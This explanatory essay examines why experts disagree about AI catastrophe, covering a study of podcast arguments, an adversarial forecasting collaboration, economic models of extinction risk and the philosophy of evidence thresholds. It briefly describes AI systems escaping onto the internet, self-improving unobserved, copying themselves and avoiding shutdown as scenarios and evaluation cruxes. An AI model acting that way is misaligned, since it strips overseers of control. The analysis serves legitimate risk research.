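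A neutral list of options isn't enough even when people share values and are unsure of the facts, so the common claim is too optimistic about those cases. The council with the sea wall already knows that it could build low or high. The hardest part is deciding how much weight to give each group of engineers, and a broker who only lists both forecasts doesn't help with that. That is why Thompson and Tuden wanted a panel that reaches a judgement. Their solution works only if the experts disagree about what the sea will do. If some of them recommend a higher wall because they expect more water, and others because they think the town should never accept a flood, a majority vote will mix the two reasons, and the council will mistake a choice about values for a finding about the tides.

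## What do experts who disagree about AI catastrophe disagree about?

Experts who disagree about AI catastrophe may differ over facts or over values, and two teams of researchers have tried to find out which. One used language models to analyze hundreds of podcast interviews, and the other had 22 people argue with one another for eight weeks. In both studies, most of the argument was about how AI will develop and whether people can control it, but neither study quite shows that the experts share values.

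### The arguments in a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The host, an AI researcher, talks to scientists, executives and writers for two or three hours at a time.

Language models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then split each summary into conclusions and premises. They sorted the premises into facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims, evaluative claims (about what is good or bad) and definitions. For example, if a guest argued that we should be worried because AI companies are racing each other and companies in a race skip safety tests, the models would record a factual premise and a causal one. They would probably also add the unstated premise that an accident would be bad, and mark it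 as implicit.

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source text and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI, three-quarters of which depended on at least one premise the guest had not stated.

Two doctoral students checked this part of the work by extracting the arguments from 30 of the summaries by hand and comparing their versions with the models'. In the first round, on output from November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. In the second, on output from June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. That is a good result, but the second round reused the same 30 summaries, and a fresh set would have been a harder test.

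The students did not check the next step, in which the models identified where two guests disagree. The podcast yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, which here means roughly the danger that AI destroys humanity or takes control of its future. The models labelled 87 of them optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different person, and marked 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as inconsistent. For those pairs, the models listed the claims that clashed and classified each clash by type. They also separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled a more basic one.

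The only measure of reliability for this step is how often the models agreed. In the debate about existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found a given clash about 74 per cent of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its type about 85 per cent of the time. These rates are respectable, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

The table shows the root disagreements in this debate and in two others, one about jobs and one about AI companionship. For each kind of premise, the baseline in brackets is its share of everything the two guests argued. If guests disagreed at random, the two numbers would be about equal.

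| Kind of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk are about causes or forecasts. Guests made many claims about the present and the past, but they disagreed about them only half as often as the baseline would suggest. About one in nine root disagreements is about values, which is also below the baseline.

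The low evaluative figure depends on which disagreements the models treated as roots. When Koçak and colleagues count every disagreement, 16.1 per cent are evaluative, almost exactly the evaluative share of the premises. So guests disagreed about values about as often as one would expect from how much they discussed them, but the models often traced those disagreements to a more basic one about what AI will do. This is reasonable in many cases, because someone who expects AI to cure diseases and someone who expects it to kill people will disagree about whether to build it.

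### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and that developers can manage them by building AI gradually. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared permanent control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven disagreements between the two arguments, including three root disagreements.

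LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree partly because they forecast different paths for AI. LeCun expects AI to reach the intelligence of a cat well before it reaches ours, so engineers can add safeguards at every stage. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep learning, eventually rewrite themselves, and meet malicious people along the way. Their four lesser disagreements all follow from this difference. For instance, LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safer through decades of small improvements, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more.

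LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagree about whether good AI systems could stop one that goes rogue. LeCun thinks they could, because many organisations will have powerful AI. Yampolskiy thinks an existential disaster allows no second chance, so there may be nobody left to organise the defence. They disagree about what history shows, too. LeCun says people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, while Yampolskiy doubts that we can learn anything about an unrecoverable mistake from recoverable ones.

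Koçak and colleagues comment that both men treat extinction as unacceptable, and that their disagreement comes down to three questions that researchers can study. This is very plausible, but the shared value is Koçak and colleagues' own reading, since neither man's argument, as the models reconstructed it, contains an evaluative premise, stated or implicit.

Yampolskiy and LeCun also apply different standards. Yampolskiy says that nobody can *guarantee* permanent safety, and LeCun says that the risks are *manageable*. A legislator could believe both and would still have to decide whether to accept a danger that engineers can manage but never eliminate, a question that experiments can't settle.

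A second pair disagrees more openly about standards of evidence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments that AI will cause extinction make no testable predictions, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject, described a specific sequence of events in which an AI finds security flaws, reaches the internet and improves itself where nobody is watching. Koçak and colleagues say this is partly a dispute about "what kind of claim is admissible as evidence." They acknowledge that their five categories don't include a separate one for such disputes, and the models classified the roots of this one as factual and causal. But how much proof to demand before acting on a warning depends partly on whether one would rather risk acting on a false warning or ignoring a true one.

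### Jobs and companionship

The debate about jobs is even more a matter of prediction. Nearly half of its root disagreements are forecasts, mostly about whether AI will create new work as earlier technologies did. Some exchanges also involve values. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether the labour market will recover without help, which are causal questions. They also disagree about whether a change that is good on average but hurts many people calls for emergency action. Even a perfect economic forecast would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what society owes the people who lose out.

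On AI companionship, by contrast, every disagreement the models found between Eugenia Kuyda and Andrew Huberman was evaluative. Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, told Fridman that 80 per cent of conversations with its AI friends made users feel better. Huberman, a neuroscientist worried about AI personas on dating apps, said that he values real human interaction. His concern is whether a chatbot can give lonely people what they were missing, not whether they feel better after talking to one.

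In this debate, evaluative and definitional disagreements appear more often than their baseline rates, but with only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, the excess could easily be chance. Optimists and pessimists contradicted each other in only a quarter of the pairs, against 82 per cent for existential risk, because many of them were talking about different things. Even so, nearly 30 per cent of the root disagreements were evaluative, against 11 per cent for existential risk. The models can evidently detect a conflict of values when guests talk about one, which makes the lower figure for existential risk more believable.

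### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people who disagree about AI risk had to answer each other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on it in 2025. The experiment was an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents are asked to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

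The organisers recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, usually over a year or two. All 11 sceptics had given AI less than a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in an earlier tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. The participants read background material, debated on an online forum and held about 35 moderated video calls, each between one sceptic and one concerned participant. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

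The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This definition is much narrower than AI catastrophic risk. It would have excluded an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people, and a permanent loss of control that left everyone alive and comfortable.

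At the start, the median sceptic put the chance at 0.10 per cent and the median concerned participant at 25 per cent. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. A broader definition, AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, also left a wide gap, with the median sceptic answering 1 per cent and the median concerned participant 32 per cent.

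The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding. At the end, each group summarized the other's best arguments, and the summaries closely matched what the other side had written for itself.

### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", events that would make people revise their estimates. The participants then made forecasts on the most promising. The outcomes of nearly all of these events would be known by the end of 2030.

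The crux expected to reduce disagreement the most was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The median sceptic thought such a finding 1 per cent likely, and the median concerned participant thought it 25 per cent likely. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

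Knowing whether METR will find the dangerous abilities would settle very little of the argument. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk at 0.2 per cent, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9 per cent. If METR found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5 per cent and Blake would barely move, so the gap between them would widen. If it didn't, Yael would go down to 19.4 per cent and the gap would narrow. Both thought the second outcome more likely, so on average they could expect the answer to narrow the gap of nearly 23 points by about one point.

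Some cruxes would have widened the gap. One crux was whether at least three of five prominent alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. That would have lowered the median estimate among concerned participants to 6 per cent, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would make no difference. The sceptics would have learned most if superforecasters had changed their minds. Each group trusted its own kind of expert, so a panel report that reassured one group might not change the other's estimates.

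Participants did not even agree on whether some evidence would be worrying or reassuring. Ten said they would worry more about a catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2070, eight said they would worry less, and four said it would make no difference. Some would take such growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. This disagreement is about causes, and would remain even if everyone made the same economic forecast.

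Participants made these forecasts within weeks of GPT-4's release, and AI has since advanced faster than many of them expected. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts thought 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. But both the sceptics and the concerned participants had said in advance that such progress would hardly change their view of the danger. If an AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant would become slightly less worried. Someone who is right about how fast AI improves may therefore still be wrong about catastrophe.

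### Different starting points

The two groups' views were much closer over a longer period. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental work. The median sceptic saw a 30 per cent chance of disaster in the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant 40 per cent, using a wider definition that included the loss of half the population and widespread misery. They differed mostly about timing, with the median concerned participant expecting AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450.

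Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to worldviews that have little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that long chains of theoretical reasoning help predict how it will change. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, including the extinction of large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to follow an argument through several steps without an example of each step.

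As a result, each side thought the other had more to prove. The sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and that all of them happening together was very unlikely, while the concerned participants said that many separate things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Both are valid ways to reason, but each makes a different outcome look like the one that needs a special explanation. Where someone puts the burden of proof can also reflect an ethical judgement about which error would be worse. But a forecaster who starts from the usual pace of change may simply be following a habit that has worked well on other questions.

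### Do they share values?

Koçak and colleagues think the two studies support each other, since both suggest that disagreements about AI risk "are not primarily moral conflicts." They anticipate the objection that people often don't state their values. In their data, 42.5 per cent of evaluative premises were implicit, a higher share than for any other kind of premise. Someone who reads only what the guests said might therefore wrongly conclude that they agree on values.

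They reply that their models recover unstated premises, so the comparison still includes hidden values, as it did in the debate about companionship. They add that participants in the adversarial collaboration argued for two months, which gave unstated values every opportunity to emerge, and still disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes.

The first reply is only partly convincing. The models add whatever premise an argument needs to reach its conclusion. An argument that people should ban superintelligence needs a premise about what is worth protecting, but an argument that nobody can control superintelligence does not. That is probably why the models found no values in LeCun's argument or Yampolskiy's.

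The second reply has a similar weakness. The collaboration asked for the probability of a precisely defined event, which people with completely different values can debate for two months without mentioning those values. Someone who would welcome the end of humanity could have submitted the same probability as someone who would die to prevent it.

A few people do have unusual values. Koçak and colleagues sorted the arguments about existential risk under five questions, one of which is whether advanced AI will be humanity's protector or its successor. Four guests, whom the models classified as optimists, argued that machines could carry life and the human legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans died out. Another suggested that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by disease, because the AI might go on to do something interesting. Some participants in the collaboration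 also said they wouldn't necessarily regard it as bad for AI to replace humans as the main force in the world. If the debate were only about how likely AI is to end human rule, all these people would appear to disagree about a forecast, or not to disagree at all.

The people in both studies were also unusual. Koçak and colleagues say that conversation on the podcast tends towards science and technology, which presumably encourages guests to talk about mechanisms. A programme that invited more clergy, trade unionists and parents might well have produced a different mix. Existential risk was the most polarised subject in the podcast material, and the researchers compared only optimists with pessimists, leaving out the few guests in between. The organisers of the collaboration chose people because they disagreed. The 2022 tournament drew on a wider group. Its median AI expert gave AI a 3 per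 cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and its median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Those experts were much less alarmed than the concerned participants of 2023, although the 2022 question was about extinction alone. Well-known disputants can therefore make expert opinion look more divided than it is, and they may be an equally poor guide to what other experts value.

### When values shape forecasts

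A more serious objection is that people may disagree about forecasts *because* they disagree about values. Researchers on cultural cognition hold that people tend to accept claims about danger that suit their group's values. Someone who dislikes regulation, for example, has a reason to doubt any danger that only regulation could reduce. Koçak and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Dan Kahan and others, which found that Americans with different cultural outlooks disagreed more about climate change when they knew more science and were better with numbers.

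If this happens with AI, a classification of arguments won't reveal it. An investor might sincerely argue that AI will develop gradually, and the models would correctly classify her argument as a forecast without showing that she found it easy to believe because she loves new technology and has money in it. The models identify the root disagreement by checking whether one disagreement would disappear if the speakers settled another. This is a test of logic, so it can't show which belief a speaker formed first. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse the reasons people express, which may differ from the reasoning that led to the opinion.

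Both studies contain a few hints. Across all the AI topics on the podcast, guests from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for every kind of extinction risk, including nuclear war and engineered disease, though the gap was widest for AI. In the collaboration, people said they would follow their own peers. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute asks how much such beliefs come from explicit argument, and how much from worldviews that are hard to put into words or from motives unrelated to the truth. It also suggests that the sceptics may have been more conscientious, since they spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines.

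None of this is strong evidence that values cause the disagreement. People in industry may know things that academics don't, and people who already worry about extinction are more likely to become experts on it. The institute thinks participants would follow their peers mostly because, if people they trust changed their minds, that would suggest there was new information. Failing to agree after eight weeks doesn't prove bias either, since most of the events that might have settled some of the disagreement were years away.

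A better test would look for beliefs that go together for no good factual reason. For example, whether an AI will resist being switched off has no logical connection with whether a licensing law would stifle small companies. If people who answer yes to one nearly always answer no to the other, even when they know a lot about both, their values or loyalties are probably influencing their answers. Neither team tested for this, so the hypothesis that values drive experts' beliefs about AI catastrophe is reasonable but unproven.

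If values shape the forecasts, better evidence could still show who is right, but it would persuade fewer people than a government adviser might hope. Koçak and colleagues worry that a dispute now mostly about forecasts and causes could harden into one about identity. An adviser who assumes that her opponents must have bad values would probably make that more likely.

### Would they want different policies?

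Neither team asked what people would want governments to do if they agreed on the probabilities. A few of the sceptics in the collaboration volunteered a partial answer. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another saw no reason for the policy response to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying, because both were far too high.

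These remarks are the best evidence in either study that the two sides share values. They also suggest that a large disagreement about probability may matter less to policy than it appears. If a 1 per cent risk justifies a strong response, a legislator doesn't need to know whether the true risk is 1 or 25 per cent.

But only a handful of people made these remarks, and most of the sceptics thought the chance of an existential catastrophe was well below 1 per cent. At the sceptics' final median of 0.12 per cent, someone might still support compulsory testing because it is cheap, but oppose a long pause in AI development because it would be expensive. Two sceptics with that same estimate could also disagree about the pause.

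## If nobody wants extinction, can values still divide people over the risk?

Values can still divide people who agree on how likely extinction is, and a simple model shows by how much.

Suppose a government has to decide once, on everyone's behalf, whether to switch on an advanced AI. If switched on, the AI will either multiply everyone's income by G or kill everyone. All sides agree that the chance it kills everyone is p, and that incomes will stay where they are if it stays off.

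Let u(c) be the value of a life at income c, where today's income counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. Let F be the weight someone gives to future people, who will never be born if everyone dies. Leaving the AI off is worth u(1) + F. Switching it on is worth u(G) + F, but only with probability 1 − p. The gamble is therefore worth taking if

p < (u(G) − u(1)) / (u(G) + F)

The top of the fraction is what success would add, and the bottom is everything people would have if the AI succeeded.

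The values used here, G = 54.6 and u(1) = 6, come from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. G = 54.6 means an income 54.6 times today's, which 40 years of growth at 10 per cent would produce. Jones bases u(1) = 6 on American safety policy, which values a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

People may disagree about how much good all that money would do. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount to the value of a life, and u(G) is 10. With a risk aversion of 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125, so the value of a life stays below 7 however rich people get, and u(G) is 6.98. The table shows the highest risk of extinction acceptable under each view.

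| | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **No weight on future people (F = 0)** | 40% | 14% |
| **Heavy weight on future people (F = 100)** | 3.6% | 0.9% |

If four people held these four views and all put the risk at 2 per cent, only the one in the bottom right would leave the AI off. At 10 per cent, both of those who care about future people would leave it off. At 20 per cent, only the person in the top left would turn it on. None of them wants extinction, and more research on the size of the risk would not resolve their disagreement.

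But the four people disagree only when the risk is between 0.9 and 40 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, the median sceptic ended with an estimate of 0.12 per cent and the median concerned participant with 20 per cent. All four people would switch the AI on if they believed the first figure, and three would refuse if they believed the second. So a dispute about the facts can still matter more than these differences in values.

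This simplified model leaves out waiting, spending on safety, growth without AI, and futures in which people survive but lose control. It also assumes that success does nothing for future people. If success improved their lives in the same proportion as ours, F would cancel out and the limits would return to 40 and 14 per cent, however much someone cared about the future.

How much people benefit from extra income is partly a factual question. Psychologists could find out whether millionaires are happier, for example, but they couldn't tell a legislator how much extra happiness would justify a given chance of killing everybody.

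### Jones's numbers

Jones's own model is less crude, because it lets people stop using the AI. Each year of use brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent chance of extinction. At today's incomes, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1 per cent chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so it makes sense to carry on. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less need of extra money. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

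With logarithmic utility, people should stop after 40 years, when incomes have risen 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33 per cent. If the only change is that extra income loses its value faster, with a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when incomes have risen by 57 per cent and the accumulated risk is 4 per cent.

A small change in the facts has an even larger effect. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, both views imply that the AI should never run. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so a government can't use the model to work out which of these situations it is in.

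In his second model, the risk comes all at once when people adopt the AI. If AI raises annual growth from 2 to 10 per cent, people with nearly logarithmic utility should accept a risk of up to 35 per cent. The limit drops to 4.9 per cent with a risk aversion of 2, and to 1.9 per cent with a risk aversion of 3. Even infinite income would raise the last two limits only to 7.1 and 2.6 per cent.

Longer lives would raise the limits much more than money would. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people could expect to live for 200 years instead of 100, the limits would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are "in the same units". Extra wealth is worth less to people who already have a lot, as a tenth car is worth much less than the first, but avoiding a death from cancer is as good as avoiding a death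 in an AI catastrophe. Two people with the same values could therefore disagree about the gamble because they disagree about what AI will do for medicine.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the risk of extinction that someone would accept. Jones lowers the rate at which he discounts later years, in the case of infinite income and a risk aversion of 2. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because there is more future to lose. If it does, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because the model adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and longer lives mean a permanently larger population. Few people who worry about future generations would accept a nine in ten chance that there won't be any, so this result is probably better evidence against adding up welfare in that way than for taking the risk.

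Jones acknowledges other weaknesses in his model. It doesn't include the option of delaying the AI until safety research has reduced the danger, though that may be the best option. It also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but many people feel that extinction is worse, and Jones says this could justify lower limits.

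Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to include growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting large risks because people would give up less by refusing the technology. Houlden later found a coding error in the part about pauses, and the corrected version recommends a pause in some cases. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that fast growth requires AI to take over nearly every step of production, since the slowest remaining step holds back the rest, but a criminal with a capable AI needs to disrupt only one to cause great harm. The danger may therefore arrive well before the wealth meant to justify it.

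These models also give everyone the same gain. Jones notes that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because extra income is worth more to them. But if the owners of AI companies kept most of the money, poor people might get little in return for the risk, even though they have the best reason to take it.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Most governments are deciding how much to spend on safety while companies build AI anyway, not whether to switch a machine on or leave it off for ever. Jones (2025) considers this spending choice in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* and finds that values matter less to it, at least if the risk is around 1 per cent.

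American agencies value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's national income per head. Jones assumes that the whole danger falls at the end of the next decade, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent.

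This calculation gives no weight to future people. If future people together count as much as everyone alive today, the figure rises to 29.5 per cent. A selfish voter and a voter who cares about posterity would both want to spend far more than any government does. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar case for catastrophes in general, arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more prevention. They think democratic governments can't base policy on longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future matter enormously, because it implies that people today should accept extreme sacrifices.

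This result depends on the assumptions, though. Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied the size of the risk, the value of life and how well spending works. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, generally because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. How much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk is a factual question, and nobody knows the answer.

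Values matter again when the estimated risk is very low. If the sceptics' 0.12 per cent replaces the 1 per cent in Jones's formula and everything else stays the same, a selfish person should spend nothing, while someone who gives future people the same weight as before should spend about 7 per cent of GDP. So two sceptics who agree on every fact could disagree about whether the government should spend nothing or several times what most countries spend on defence.

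### The surgery analogy

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people alive today. This surprised many of his readers, since he is a philosopher known for arguing that extinction would be terrible mainly because of all the people who would never exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and without better medicine everyone now alive will eventually die.

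His simplest model compares two life expectancies. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that age's death rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

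Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety improves. Waiting is worthwhile until the loss from another year of ordinary deaths exceeds the gain from that year's safety work. Suppose that a launch today would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Under Bostrom's basic formula, the best choice is to wait about nine years and launch when the risk has fallen to 32 per cent.

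People who agree on all the facts and want to live as long as possible can still want different AI policies, because they expect to live for different lengths of time. Someone with ten years left should want to launch immediately, when the risk is 50 per cent. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years, until the risk has fallen to 23 per cent. Bostrom accepts that the old, the ill and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and healthy, and adds that giving priority to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

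Bostrom's more elaborate models lead to slightly more cautious conclusions. In them, he gives less weight to distant years and assumes that a person's thousandth year is worth less than the fiftieth. He also assumes that safety research will go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many cases, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He warns that real pauses could backfire, for example by moving the work to secret military projects, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

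Readers who discussed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online objected that the choice of ethical view had settled the answer in advance. They argued that if only people now alive count, and only AI can save them from ageing, then obviously they should take an enormous risk. One reader pointed out that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and we might never have been born. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold this view all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and that it's useful to work out what each part implies.

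One reader in the same discussion thought people care rather little about the future, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the plainest way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that any politician would be horrified by a world in which everyone lived happily but nobody could have children. Both could be right. In the worked example, F matters even when it is well below 100. If future people count only as much as those now alive (F = 6), the limits fall from 40 to 25 per cent and from 14 to under 8 per cent.

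People who write about AI disagree about F. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues against giving extinction special moral weight and for treating AI like housing, medicine or any other policy question. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors to take larger ones.

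In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström raises a different objection, that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody builds superintelligence. Bostrom told his online critics that his analysis leaves open who should decide. He compared it to the odds for an operation, which a patient may want to know before making the final decision. That is a fair answer, but the analogy makes the problem clearer. A surgeon operates on one person who has agreed to it, whereas a company that launches superintelligence risks the lives of eight billion people, most of whom nobody has asked. Someone might gladly accept a 10 per cent risk for herself and still think that nobody has the right to impose it on her neighbours. No value of F or degree of risk aversion represents that belief.

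### How much evidence is enough?

Researchers who advise governments seldom have an agreed probability of catastrophe. They have experiments and arguments that support different conclusions, and must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to call a system dangerous. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this kind of decision depends on values. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is sufficient, and how much is sufficient depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk".

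Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, showed that scientists make such judgements long before they announce a conclusion. In her main example, pathologists examined slides of rat livers to find out whether dioxin causes cancer. Some slides were ambiguous, and experts counted different numbers of tumours in the same tissue. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes the study less likely to miss a real danger but more likely to find a harmless chemical dangerous. Douglas thinks values may help scientists decide how much evidence to require, but can't serve as evidence.

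A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, such as a licensing law that holds back a harmless technology, and let M be the cost of a missed disaster. Suppose that acting would prevent the disaster. If its probability is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

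p > C / (C + M)

If a missed disaster is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a government should act once the probability exceeds 1 per cent. If it is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. Two legislators who both put the risk at 5 per cent would vote differently if one held the first view and the other held the second.

The formula for the AI gamble is a special case of this one. In that gamble, a false alarm takes away the riches people would have had, so C is u(G) − u(1). A missed disaster takes away the lives they have now and the future, so M is u(1) + F. With logarithmic utility and no weight on future people, C is 4 and M is 6, which again gives 40 per cent.

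C and M depend partly on facts. One legislator may think a false alarm would be expensive because she expects licences to ruin small companies, and evidence could show that she is wrong. The threshold also rises if acting might not work. If a law had an even chance of preventing the disaster, the 1 per cent threshold would become about 2 per cent.

Arguments about the burden of proof are often arguments about this threshold. Uncertainty is a reason to go ahead under a law that lets a company sell a product until a regulator proves it harmful, but a reason to wait if the company must first prove the product safe, as most countries require for medicines. When Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee that superintelligence will stay under control, he sets the threshold close to zero. Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof may set it very high, or he may think the danger is so improbable that ordinary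 evidence couldn't establish it. An adviser can find out which he means by asking what he would do if he believed the chance was 5 per cent.

### Safe enough to release?

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. Scientists often can't weigh how bad a mistake would be, because people use the same finding for many purposes. The chance that a batch of polio vaccine contains live virus matters much more if the vaccine is for children than if it is for animals. In a related defence, Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that when scientists can't give a reliable probability, they can hedge until what they say is beyond reasonable doubt, for instance by reporting what would follow under stated assumptions or what the evidence doesn't rule out.

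Suppose a company asks outside evaluators whether a new AI model is safe enough to release. It worries most that the model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The evaluators recruit novices, give them the model and a harmless version of the task, and record 300 attempts, none of which succeeds. By ordinary statistics, the evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below 1 per cent.

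If the researchers announce that the model is safe enough, they have decided that a success rate of just under 1 per cent is tolerable, which the experiment does not show. They would do better to follow Jeffrey's advice and report the rate without judging whether it is tolerable. The company might then let 20 hospitals use the model under supervision, or let anyone download it, and a rate that is acceptable in the first case might be too high in the second.

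Rudner had anticipated this reply, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted a claim about what that probability is. The evaluators' 1 per cent depends on their earlier decisions about how long each novice could spend and what counted as success. If 11 novices completed every step but the last, an evaluator who is most afraid of missing a danger would count them as successes, and the rate would be nearly 4 per cent.

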